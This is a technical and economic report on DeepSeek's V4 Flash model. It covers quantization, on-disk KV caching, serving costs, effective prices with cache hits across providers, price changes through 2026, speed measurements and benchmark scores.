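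Models usually store each parameter in 16 or 8 bits. V4 Flash uses 4 bits for the routed experts, which hold almost all of its parameters, and mostly 8 bits for the rest. This makes the download 160 GB, compared with about 284 GB if every parameter used 8 bits. The smaller size reduces the number of chips needed and the amount of data fetched at each step. vLLM's launch instructions use four of Nvidia's B200 chips for V4 Flash and eight for V4 Pro, and *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* used only two B200s for its experiments with Flash.

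A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so rounding a finished model that coarsely can damage it. DeepSeek instead simulated the rounding during the last stage of training so that the model could adapt to it. Hosts that compress models further to save memory have less to gain with V4 Flash, because the standard version is already at 4 bits where it matters most.

Of the 512 numbers in each cache entry, the 64 that encode position are kept at 16 bits and the other 448 are stored at 8 bits. DeepSeek also reduced the indexer's scores from 32 to 16 bits. This doubled the speed of picking the top entries, and the selection still included 99.7% of those that full-precision scores would have picked. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so storing experts at 4 bits mainly saves memory for now. DeepSeek expects that future hardware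 could do the 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficiently.

When the experts are spread over many chips, tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to travel back. The provider pays for any time the chips spend waiting for these transfers. To reduce this waiting, DeepSeek wrote a fused kernel, a single program for the chip that divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While the chips calculate one wave, the tokens for the next wave are on their way and the results of the previous one are going back.

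This hides the transfers completely only if the chip's connections are fast enough to keep up with its computation. In DeepSeek's analysis, processing one token with one expert takes 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the expert's inner width. That is 2d operations per byte. V4 Flash's experts have a width of 2,048, so the transfers add no time as long as the chip can do at most 4,096 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. V4 Pro's experts are wider, which raises the limit to 6,144 and makes that model slightly easier to serve over slow connections.

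DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for general use over strong versions that did not combine the steps, and up to 1.96 times where response time matters most, such as fast agent serving. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and released the code for Nvidia's, so other hosts can use it. LMSYS had built it into SGLang by the day after V4's release.

V4 Flash also has a small module, carried over from V3, that predicts upcoming tokens. The main model checks several of these tokens in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. LMSYS got about 2.5 tokens per pass this way, so the chips had to fetch the parameters less than half as often.

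### The on-disk KV cache

Soon after the release, OpenRouter recorded 46 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio and Huang's rates, a machine that processed all its input from scratch would spend about 85% of its time doing so. But much of the input consists of conversations that the provider has already processed, with a little new text at the end.

DeepSeek therefore saves the KV cache to disk after a request. When a later request starts with the same text (a shared prefix), the server loads the saved entries instead of recalculating them. Compression makes this practical by reducing the entries to about 3,500 bytes per token, or roughly 105 MB for a 30,000-token conversation. Loading them is far less work than running 30,000 tokens through 13 billion active parameters each, so DeepSeek can charge much less for a cache hit than for new input.

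In the earlier example of an agent that makes 20 calls, a server with a perfect cache has to process only 25,200 of the 390,000 tokens that the agent sends, or 6.5%. These are the first 10,000 tokens and, in each of the next 19 calls, the 800 new tokens that the model did not write itself.

The server still has to reprocess any leftover tokens at the end of the prefix, because CSA and HCA entries exist only for complete groups of tokens. The sliding-window entries are a bigger problem because they are uncompressed and exist in every layer. Saving them for the whole text would take about eight times as much space as saving the compressed entries, and almost all of that space would be wasted, since a later request needs only the entries for the last 128 tokens.

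DeepSeek considered three solutions:

- Save the window for every token. A hit then needs no recomputation of the window, but the disks have to write a great deal of data that nobody reads.
- Save it at regular intervals. The server loads the latest saved point before the end of the prefix and recalculates what follows.
- Save none of it and rebuild it when needed. Each layer's window depends on the 128 tokens before it in the layer below, so the server has to reprocess 128 × 43 = 5,504 tokens.

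Rebuilding the window means reprocessing 5,504 tokens, which is about 1% of a 500,000-token document. For an agent with a 10,000-token conversation, it would mean reprocessing more than half of the text at each step. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, rebuilding took too much computation to be practical. DeepSeek instead saved the window at the end of each request's input and again at the end of its output, and sized the disks so that entries typically lasted more than 72 hours. Even so, the windows took up nearly half of the disk cache. One saved window needs about as much space as the compressed entries for 1,000 tokens, so short turns in a conversation fill the disks quickly.

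A request can reuse only a prefix that ends at a saved point. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* describes a customer who sends the same financial report three times with different questions. The second request gets no cache hit because the first saved point came after the first question. The server then detects that the two requests share the report and saves it separately, so the third request can reuse it. The service also saves points at fixed intervals in long texts. DeepSeek does not guarantee a hit rate, and a change near the start of a prompt, such as an updated time, prevents the service from reusing the cache for anything after it.

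Other providers need their own caches, because without one they would have to reprocess each agent's whole conversation at every step. V4's mix of attention types makes these caches harder to build, because existing software was generally built for models whose layers all store the same kind of entry for the same stretch of text. LMSYS wrote a new system that can discard old windows while keeping the compressed entries for reuse, and vLLM divides the different entries into blocks that each cover 256 tokens.

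DeepSeek reduced the cost further in V4.1 Flash. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network, nearly twice as many as V4 Flash, but activates only 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. It drops HCA, and groups of layers share one set of compressed entries. The server keeps windows in ordinary memory for only a few minutes. If a window is missing, the server rebuilds an approximate version from the last 128 tokens instead of an exact one from thousands. By DeepSeek's figures, V4.1 Flash needs about an eighth of V4 Flash's disk space for the same work.

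The approximation seems to do little harm. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports a test of a related shortcut that runs the later layers on only the last 128 tokens of the input. The shortcut made input processing 1.37 to 1.56 times as fast, depending on the chips. With or without it, the model answered competition mathematics problems correctly in 453 of 480 attempts.

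### What the design gives up

An entry that averages several tokens loses some of their detail, and the indexer can pick the wrong entries. Both problems should show most clearly when a model must find something specific in a very long text. DeepSeek ran two such tests at one million tokens. MRCR tests whether the model can retrieve particular items from its context, and CorpusQA is closer to real work with large collections of documents.

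| Score at one million tokens | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, no reasoning | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| V4 Flash, high reasoning | 76.9 | 59.3 |
| V4 Flash, maximum reasoning | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| V4 Pro, maximum reasoning | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |

V4 Flash was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 on both tests but slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without reasoning, its MRCR score halves and its CorpusQA score falls by about three quarters, so a customer who turns reasoning off to save output tokens loses much of the benefit of the long context. DeepSeek also found that retrieval in the V4 series was stable up to 128,000 tokens and became visibly worse beyond that.

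The scores do not show how much of the gap is due to compression. V4 Pro compresses text by the same ratios, but its CSA layers read 1,024 entries instead of 512 and it has far more parameters, so either difference could explain its lead. Despite the compression, V4 Flash scored higher than its predecessor, V3.2, on LongBench-V2, a test of long-text understanding, before the final stages of training (44.7 versus 40.2).

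The design is also complicated, as DeepSeek acknowledges. The company kept many components that had worked in early trials to reduce risk, and said it would look for a simpler design in future. The complexity means that hosts have more software to write and can make more mistakes in it. An early version of Huang's system ran at about 60 tokens a second but produced incorrect results because one routine returned zeros and another put its outputs in the wrong order.

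### Independent estimates of serving cost

Huang's measurements suggest that the four-accelerator machine would earn about $4.70 an hour at V4 Flash's release prices if it handled 46 input tokens for each output token, with none of the input cached. This has to cover the hardware, electricity and any idle time, so an owner of such old equipment would probably have little room to undercut DeepSeek. The estimate combines separate tests of input and output, and a machine doing both at once might handle less traffic.

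Serving models costs much less per token on newer chips. *Agentic Inference Costs*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates what large cloud companies would pay to serve models in long agent conversations. For an August version of V4 Pro, the estimates range from about $0.008 per million tokens on Nvidia's B200 to $0.018 on AMD's MI355X. For V4.1 Flash, they are $0.004 on Nvidia's B300 and $0.006 on the MI355X, roughly a third of V4 Pro's cost on the same chips.

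The April V4 Flash shares V4 Pro's design and has about a quarter of its active parameters, so it should also cost considerably less to serve. Its cache is larger than V4.1 Flash's, which would put it at a disadvantage in long conversations. The estimates are far below the $0.14 list price for input partly because agents repeat most of their input. Smaller providers would pay more for the same chips.

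## What V4 Flash costs in use

In late May 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens, or $0.0028 if they were loaded from the cache, and $0.28 per million output tokens. Agents send mostly repeated text, which can be loaded from the cache, so a developer who budgets all input at $0.14 can overestimate the bill by a factor of ten.

V4 Flash's cached price was higher at launch. On April 24, it was $0.028, according to *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On April 27, DeepSeek cut the price of cache hits across its whole API to a tenth of what it had been, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). V4 Flash's other two prices stayed the same.

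DeepSeek also discounted V4 Pro by 75%, to $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. The discount was supposed to end on May 5, but DeepSeek extended it and then made it permanent on May 22, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*, by the newsletter writer karozieminski (2026). With so many prices in circulation, published comparisons were often wrong. The Next Web gave V4 Pro's launch price for input as $0.145, which was the price for cached input, while uncached input was $1.74. In August, karozieminski found price trackers that still listed V4 Pro at four times its real price.

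### The effective price

The effective price is the average that a customer pays per million input tokens once cache hits are counted:

effective input price = hit rate × cached price + (1 − hit rate) × uncached price

The hit rate is the share of input tokens that the server loads from its cache. At DeepSeek's May prices, V4 Flash's input cost $0.14 per million tokens with no cache hits, $0.071 at a 50% hit rate, and $0.017 at a 90% hit rate.

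OpenRouter calculates an effective price for each provider from its real traffic and updates it hourly. On May 25, minimaxir saw an effective price of $0.018 for V4 Flash from DeepSeek. Solving 0.018 = 0.0028h + 0.14(1 − h) gives a cache hit rate h of about 89%, which means DeepSeek's servers had already processed roughly nine in ten of the input tokens they received for V4 Flash through OpenRouter.

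Hy3 preview cost more in use than V4 Flash from DeepSeek, despite its lower input price of $0.066 per million tokens. OpenRouter's headline price for V4 Flash that day was $0.10, presumably from a provider that charged less than DeepSeek. Hy3 preview's only provider, SiliconFlow, charged 44% of the input price for cache hits, or about $0.029. This brought its effective price to $0.034, nearly double that of V4 Flash from DeepSeek.

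These figures imply a cache hit rate of about 87% for Hy3 preview, almost the same as V4 Flash's, so the difference in effective price came from the price of cached tokens. Even if every input token had been a cache hit, Hy3 preview would have cost more than $0.018. At equal hit rates, V4 Flash's input was cheaper when more than about 74% of the tokens came from the cache. At the launch price for cached tokens, before the April cut, V4 Flash's effective price would have been about $0.040, and Hy3 preview would have been the cheaper model.

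minimaxir found that DeepSeek charged 2% of its input price for cache hits, while the other V4 Flash providers charged between 20% and 50% of theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically charged 10% for their latest models. minimaxir attributed DeepSeek's low price for cache hits to V4's new caching method, which DeepSeek, as its inventor, was best placed to use.

### One agent session

Suppose an agent makes 30 calls to fix a bug. The first call sends 10,000 input tokens, and each later call resends the previous call's input plus 2,000 new tokens, so the last call sends 68,000. The model writes 500 output tokens per call. Over the whole session, the agent sends 1.17 million input tokens, of which only 68,000 are new, and receives 15,000 output tokens.

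If the cache works perfectly, the session costs this much at DeepSeek:

- 68,000 new input tokens at $0.14 per million: $0.0095
- 1,102,000 cached input tokens at $0.0028 per million: $0.0031
- 15,000 output tokens at $0.28 per million: $0.0042

The total is $0.0168, or about 1.7 cents. Without any caching, the same session would cost $0.168. (The example counts the model's own earlier answers as new input. DeepSeek can cache those too, which would bring the bill down to about 1.5 cents.)

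The table applies the same calculation to other sellers and models. Doubleword, a hosting company that mainly sells delayed processing, listed lower prices than DeepSeek for uncached input and output. SiliconFlow listed the same prices as DeepSeek except for cached input, where it charged DeepSeek's launch price. GPT-5.5's prices for uncached input and output are from Willison, and its cached input price is calculated as 10% of the uncached price, the ratio minimaxir reported for OpenAI's latest models.

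| Model and seller | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, DeepSeek | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.017 |
| V4 Flash, Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 | $0.031 |
| Hy3 preview, SiliconFlow | $0.066 | $0.029 | $0.26 | $0.040 |
| V4 Flash, SiliconFlow | $0.14 | $0.028 | $0.28 | $0.045 |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.047 |
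| GPT-5.5, OpenAI | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $1.34 |

Doubleword's listed prices for new input and output are 36% lower than DeepSeek's, but the session costs 84% more on Doubleword. The difference comes from cached tokens, which make up about 71% of the Doubleword bill and 18% of the DeepSeek bill. Hy3 preview has the lowest listed input price in the table, but the session costs more than twice as much with it as with V4 Flash from DeepSeek. V4 Pro, the much larger model, costs only slightly more from DeepSeek than V4 Flash does from SiliconFlow.

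The cached price matters more in longer sessions. With 100 calls instead of 30, cached tokens would make up about 41% of the bill even at DeepSeek's price.

The session costs 80 times as much with GPT-5.5 as with V4 Flash if both models make the same number of calls and write equally long answers, which is unlikely for a difficult bug. A stronger model may finish in fewer steps, but it would have to be far more efficient to make up the difference. OpenRouter's 5.5% fee on credits adds less than a tenth of a cent to the V4 Flash session.

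DeepSeek had just announced its own coding agent platform, which charged half the usual input price but 20% of the input price for cache hits, and minimaxir couldn't tell whether that would save money. If the 20% applied to the halved price, the formula gives an input cost for this session of about 2 cents on the platform and 1.3 cents through the API, so a developer with many cache hits would pay less through the API.

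### When the saving disappears

The example session has a hit rate of 94%, slightly above the average OpenRouter measured for DeepSeek. At the average effective price of $0.018, it would cost 2.5 cents instead of 1.7.

Changing providers mid-conversation is one cause of cache misses, because providers don't share their caches. If OpenRouter sent the 20th call of the session to a different provider that also charged $0.14, that provider would bill 46,000 repeated tokens at full price. This would add 0.6 cents, more than a third of the original bill.

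Customers can avoid this by always using the same provider, but they get the $0.018 price only if that provider is DeepSeek. minimaxir pointed out that some programs that connect through OpenRouter may not let users choose a provider. OpenRouter's default routing favours low prices. If it compares listed prices for uncached input, a provider charging $0.09 gets about 2.4 times as many first tries as DeepSeek, so an agent could end up with a higher bill.

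Changes near the start of the prompt can be even more expensive. If the agent put the current time at the top of every request, the session would cost close to the full 16.8 cents. The developer may not notice, because the quality of the answers and the listed prices stay the same.

One-off prompts can't reuse cached input from earlier requests, so their cost depends on the listed prices for uncached input and output. Summarizing 1,000 unrelated documents, each with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost $1.54 at DeepSeek, $0.99 at Doubleword and $0.79 with Hy3 preview. Doubleword also had a batch service that returned results within 24 hours and charged $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.09 per million output tokens, which would reduce the cost to about $0.55.

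Minimaxir suspected that a large data-processing app was behind Hy3 preview's popularity. If about 87% of the input came from the cache, one-off prompts can't account for most of the traffic, but an app that sends the same long instructions with each document could produce that hit rate. Such a customer could have paid less by using V4 Flash from DeepSeek, unless it was unwilling to send its data there.

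### The cost of a benchmark run

Prices per token leave out how many tokens a model needs to finish a task. Artificial Analysis measures this by running models through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, and adding up the bill. These were the costs at V4's release:

| Model | Cost of the full test suite |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4,811 |
| V4 Pro | $1,071 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $948 |
| GLM-5.1 | $544 |
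| V4 Flash | $113 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $71 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $67 |

V4 Flash cost about 1/43 as much as Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a quarter as much as GLM-5.1, another Chinese open-weight model. It cost more than its predecessor, V3.2, even though DeepSeek designed it to be cheap to run.

Output accounted for about 60% of V4 Flash's bill. The model used 240 million output tokens, which cost $67 at $0.28 per million. V4 Pro, which Artificial Analysis called one of the most token-intensive models it had tested, used 190 million. Claude Opus 4.7's listed prices were 36 times V4 Flash's for input and 89 times for output, but its bill was only 43 times as large. Since so much of the test was output, this suggests that V4 Flash lost some of its price advantage by using more output tokens.

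Output makes up a smaller share of the bill in ordinary use than in the benchmark. Soon after the release, OpenRouter recorded 46 input tokens for every output token. At that ratio and the effective price of $0.018, output would make up about a quarter of a customer's spending at DeepSeek. A developer who mainly asks V4 Flash hard questions with little context will have bills closer to the benchmark's, and could save a lot by limiting how long the model reasons.

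V4 Pro's price cut lowered its benchmark cost to about $268, according to The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Price Cut Made Permanent At 75%*. That was 2.4 times V4 Flash's cost at launch, down from 9.5 times before the cut. By late May, choosing V4 Flash therefore saved much less than it had in April.

Artificial Analysis later published average costs per test, which Reuters reported. V4 Flash 0731, the version DeepSeek released on July 31, cost 3 cents, compared with 86 cents for Kimi K3, $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Claude Fable 5. Those three models all scored higher on the tests. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* compares models with more similar scores. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cost 50 cents per task, about 17 times as much as V4 Flash 0731, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost only 5 cents.

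### Peak prices from August 17

V4 Flash 0731 initially cost the same as the April version. DeepSeek had already said it would double its prices during busy hours, but as of August 5 it hadn't set a date, according to karozieminski. DeepSeek (2026) announced the new prices on August 13. They took effect at 16:00 UTC on August 16, which was midnight on August 17 in Beijing.

Prices also rose off-peak. V4 Flash's output price went from $0.28 to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak times, and its uncached input price went from $0.14 to $0.22 off-peak and $0.44 at peak times. The table shows DeepSeek's prices for its Flash models and what the 30-call session would have cost under each.

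| Effective from | Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.028 | $0.28 | $0.045 |
| April 27 | V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.017 |
| August 17, off-peak | V4 Flash 0731 | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | $0.033 |
| August 17, peak | V4 Flash 0731 | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 | $0.065 |
| September 10, off-peak | V4.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.023 |
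| September 10, peak | V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.045 |

At peak times, the session cost almost four times as much in late August as it had in May. The much larger increase in the headline of Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) probably refers to V4 Pro's cached price, which rose from $0.003625 to $0.044 at peak times. Caixin described the change as a break from the long price war among Chinese AI developers.

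The September version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. They match the working day in China and make up 35 of the week's 168 hours. A developer in New York could work from nine to five without paying peak prices, while one in Copenhagen would pay them for most of the morning. An earlier version of the policy also applied peak prices on weekends.

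DeepSeek said it was changing prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The peak surcharge fits that explanation, because it encourages customers to move work that can wait to off-peak hours. The higher off-peak prices suggest that DeepSeek also wanted more revenue or less demand overall. Rai noted that DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to go public.

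### Competitors' price cuts

DeepSeek raised its prices just after OpenAI cut some of its own. On July 30, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's prices by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. After August 17, V4 Flash cost more than Luna for uncached input, both peak and off-peak, and for output at peak times.

Luna's cached price would be $0.02 if OpenAI charged its usual 10%. The 30-call session would then cost 5.4 cents with Luna, compared with 3.3 cents off-peak and 6.5 cents at peak with V4 Flash. On Artificial Analysis' tests, V4 Flash's cost per task would have risen from 3 cents to roughly 5 to 7 cents off-peak, about the same as Luna's or slightly more. So for a few weeks, V4 Flash was not clearly cheaper than Luna.

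DeepSeek cut prices again on September 10, when it replaced V4 Flash on its own API with V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek (2026) explained that the new model's smaller cache let it serve more users at a lower cost. Requests that used the old model name went to V4.1 Flash. According to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), DeepSeek also planned to move V4 Pro's customers to V4.1 Flash at the lower price, but abandoned the plan.

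V4.1 Flash's off-peak input prices were only 7% above V4 Flash's May prices, but its output price was more than twice as high. The session cost about a third more than in May, mostly because of output. Customers who send agents through long conversations therefore recovered most of what they had lost in August, while those who use a lot of reasoning recovered less.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) compares cached prices using an agent that reads the same 500,000 tokens 100 times. Those reads cost $0.15 with V4.1 Flash off-peak, $15 with Kimi K3, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Claude Opus 5. The comparison leaves out new input and output, where the price differences are smaller. Sol costs about 133 times as much as V4.1 Flash for the cached reads, but about 45 times as much in the 30-call session, which also includes new input and output.

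Franzen's price table lists two models cheaper than V4.1 Flash: Meta's Muse Spark Contributor, at $0.10 for input and $0.20 for output, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash, at $0.10 and $0.30. Customers may not always check which option is cheapest for their own mix of tokens. In a July survey of 170 companies by VentureBeat, Franzen's publication, only 47% said they rigorously tracked the cost of their AI computing and the return on it.

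Other companies that hosted V4.1 Flash soon competed with DeepSeek on cached input too. On October 8, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers. Relace had the lowest input price, $0.018, less than an eighth of DeepSeek's off-peak price. But it charged $0.01 for cached input and $1.00 for output, so the session would cost 2.7 cents there, compared with 2.3 cents at DeepSeek off-peak. Morph charged $0.023 for input, $0.01 for cached input and only $0.424 for output. The session would cost 1.9 cents there, less than at DeepSeek at any hour, if Morph's cache worked as well as DeepSeek's.

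### Prices at the end of the year

DeepSeek kept its token prices when it updated V4.1 Flash on October 17. Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas* (2026) pointed out that any savings therefore had to come from using fewer tokens per task. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* put the cost of a coding task at about $0.20. This can't be compared with the $0.03 for V4 Flash 0731, which was an average over a different set of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reported that, among comparable models, only Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6-Pro was cheaper than V4.1 Flash on Artificial Analysis' measure of cost per task.

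The September prices still applied in late November, when DeepSeek's Android app began showing users what each chat would cost at API rates. The app remained free. 聯合新聞網's *一句「你好」值0.00258元 DeepSeek App可查token消耗帳單* gives an example in which saying hello would cost 0.000528 yuan, based on peak prices of 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens. These match the yuan prices in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026).

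By then, V4 Flash itself was available only from other hosts. Doubleword stopped serving the April version on October 30 and recommended V4 Flash 0731 instead. On December 4, OpenRouter listed V4 Flash 0731 at $0.045 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). The input price had been $0.046 on December 2 and $0.13 on December 3. Despite the headline, DeepSeek probably didn't cause these changes, since it had retired the model from its own API in September. More likely, OpenRouter's listed price switched between providers.

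## How fast and how capable V4 Flash is

In the spring of 2026, V4 Flash typically generated 80 to 100 tokens per second, more than twice as fast as V4 Pro. It began to answer after about a second with reasoning turned off, but often took over a minute with it on. In tests it nearly matched V4 Pro at repairing code and solving mathematics problems, but it was much worse at recalling facts, and it almost always made up an answer when it couldn't recall a fact.

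### Three measures of speed

The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of output. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that. The time to finish a task depends on both, and also on how many tokens the model writes. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* estimates the time for a 500-token answer in this way:

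total time = time to first token + reasoning tokens ÷ output speed + 500 ÷ output speed

The table shows its measurements of V4 Flash from early June, with reasoning turned off. They are medians over 72 hours for requests with 10,000 input tokens. The last column shows the result of the formula.

| Provider | Time to first token | Output speed (tokens per second) | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
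| Makora | 0.96 s | 256.2 | 2.9 s |
| DeepSeek | 1.29 s | 98.8 | 6.4 s |
| CoreWeave | 1.30 s | 92.9 | 6.7 s |
| GMI | 4.52 s | 136.1 | 8.2 s |

GMI generated tokens 38% faster than DeepSeek but started more than three seconds later, so it finished first only if the answer was longer than about 1,160 tokens. An agent that makes many short calls would have run faster with DeepSeek.

OpenRouter's measurements were similar. In mid-May, the best results among V4 Flash's providers were 106 tokens per second and 0.48 seconds to the first token, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, which republishes OpenRouter's figures. At the end of May, Design for Online listed V4 Pro at 33 tokens per second and 1.16 seconds to the first token.

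### How reasoning cancels a high output speed

When a model reasons, the first token it returns is usually part of the reasoning, so the time to the first answer token better reflects how long a user waits for a reply. Codersera (2026), a recruitment company for developers, copied Artificial Analysis' figures for this soon after the release. The wait was 67 seconds at Novita, 68 at SiliconFlow and 70 at DeepSeek, with output speeds of 81 to 86 tokens per second. Without reasoning, DeepSeek took about one second. At DeepSeek's output speed, the extra 69 seconds correspond to roughly 5,600 tokens of reasoning.

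Suppose a customer asks DeepSeek's V4 Flash a question that needs this much reasoning and a 500-token answer:

- Wait for the first token: 1 second
- 5,600 reasoning tokens at 81.3 tokens per second: 69 seconds
- 500 answer tokens at the same speed: 6 seconds

The total is 76 seconds, so the customer gets fewer than seven answer tokens per second. V4 Pro ran at about 35 tokens per second on DeepSeek's servers, but without reasoning it would finish a 500-token answer in about 15 seconds. A provider would have to run V4 Flash at more than 400 tokens per second for it to reason and answer in that time.

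Long agent tasks take much more time than single answers. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists an August version of V4 Pro, at maximum reasoning, as taking 12.5 minutes per task at the fastest provider and 18.1 minutes at DeepSeek.

Some Western models were faster than V4 Flash usually was. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a later model, averaged 302 tokens per second across its providers but took 7.5 seconds to produce its first token. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, completed tasks in about half the time its predecessor took, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

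The provider can affect speed as much as the model does, however. Makora was running V4 Flash at 256 tokens per second in June. By late September, Artificial Analysis measured the April version of V4 Pro at 79 tokens per second from DeepSeek and 174 from Microsoft Azure. V4 Pro, the larger model, was faster on Azure than V4 Flash had been at most providers in the June table.

The April V4 Flash's speed also varied widely between providers later in the year. In autumn, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page listed output speeds from 28 to 145 tokens per second and waits of 0.32 to 4 seconds for the first token. With maximum reasoning, the first answer token took 7 seconds at Parasail and DeepInfra but 52 seconds at SiliconFlow, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

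Under Artificial Analysis' new method, the median wait for V4 Flash was 7.3 seconds, compared with 19.2 seconds for open-weight models of similar size (Artificial Analysis). The 7.3 seconds can't be compared directly with the wait of about 70 seconds in spring, because Artificial Analysis now averages single questions with steps from agent sessions, which presumably need less reasoning each. Its output speed now includes the initial wait as well, as Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420* explains, so the 93 tokens per second on that page can't be compared with the June figures either.

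### Concurrency limits and bulk work

A customer with a million documents to process cares less about the speed of one answer than about how many requests can run at once. In early June, DeepSeek allowed 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4 Flash and 500 for V4 Pro. The maximum number of requests per hour is:

requests per hour = concurrency limit × 3,600 ÷ seconds per request

At 6.4 seconds per request, V4 Flash without reasoning could process about 1.4 million documents an hour, so the job would take roughly 42 minutes. V4 Pro without reasoning would need eight to nine hours, because each request takes more than twice as long and only a fifth as many can run at once.

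V4 Flash would also need more than eight hours if it used 5,600 reasoning tokens per document. V4 Pro would take about four days with the same number. These estimates assume 500-token answers and no loss of speed at full load, so real jobs would probably take longer.

For agents, the limit applies roughly to how many are waiting for the model at the same time. A company can run more than 2,500 agents at once because some will be busy using tools. A customer who needs more capacity can also spread the work over other providers, but this splits the cache.

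### Reasoning modes and benchmark scores

V4 Flash has three reasoning modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. Non-think answers directly and is meant for routine tasks. Think High works through a problem before answering, and Think Max reasons for as long as it usefully can. DeepSeek trained each mode with a different context allowance and length penalty. Think Max also adds an instruction to break the problem down completely, test the logic against unusual cases and write out every step.

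DeepSeek gave the modes 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens of context in its knowledge and reasoning tests. Reasoning is on by default in its API, so customers who want the one-second response have to turn it off.

When V4 Flash uses tools, it keeps all its earlier reasoning in the conversation, even after a new message from the user. This spares an agent from working out the same plan again but makes every later request longer. In ordinary chats, the model discards old reasoning when the user sends a new message. Some agent programs send tool results as user messages, which can prevent the model from keeping its reasoning. DeepSeek recommends Non-think for those programs.

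The table compares the three modes of V4 Flash with V4 Pro at maximum reasoning. All scores are percentages except GDPval-AA, which is a rating like those in chess.

| Test | Task | Flash, none | Flash, high | Flash, max | Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 37.7 |
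| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE Verified | Repairing real software projects | 73.7 | 78.6 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Multi-step work in a command line | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | – | 53.5 | 73.2 | 83.4 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions from memory | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 57.9 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work tasks | – | – | 1395 | 1554 |

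Reasoning more than doubles the mathematics score but adds only about five points on SWE Verified. This is likely because a coding agent can run its program, read the error and try again, while a model solving a mathematics problem has to find its own mistakes. Going from high to maximum reasoning adds almost 20 points on BrowseComp but less than half a point on each of SWE Verified and Terminal Bench, so coding customers gain little from the extra wait.

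V4 Flash is close to V4 Pro on mathematics and on SWE Verified. The 1.6-point difference on SWE Verified amounts to eight of the test's 500 tasks, which could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6, so V4 Flash was also near the best closed models on this test.

The gaps on Terminal Bench and SimpleQA-Verified are much larger, and more reasoning doesn't close them. Without reasoning, V4 Pro scored 59.1 on Terminal Bench and 45.0 on SimpleQA-Verified, higher than V4 Flash with maximum reasoning on both. A customer with similar tasks could get better results from V4 Pro without reasoning, and perhaps get them sooner. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6 on SimpleQA-Verified, far ahead of both V4 models.

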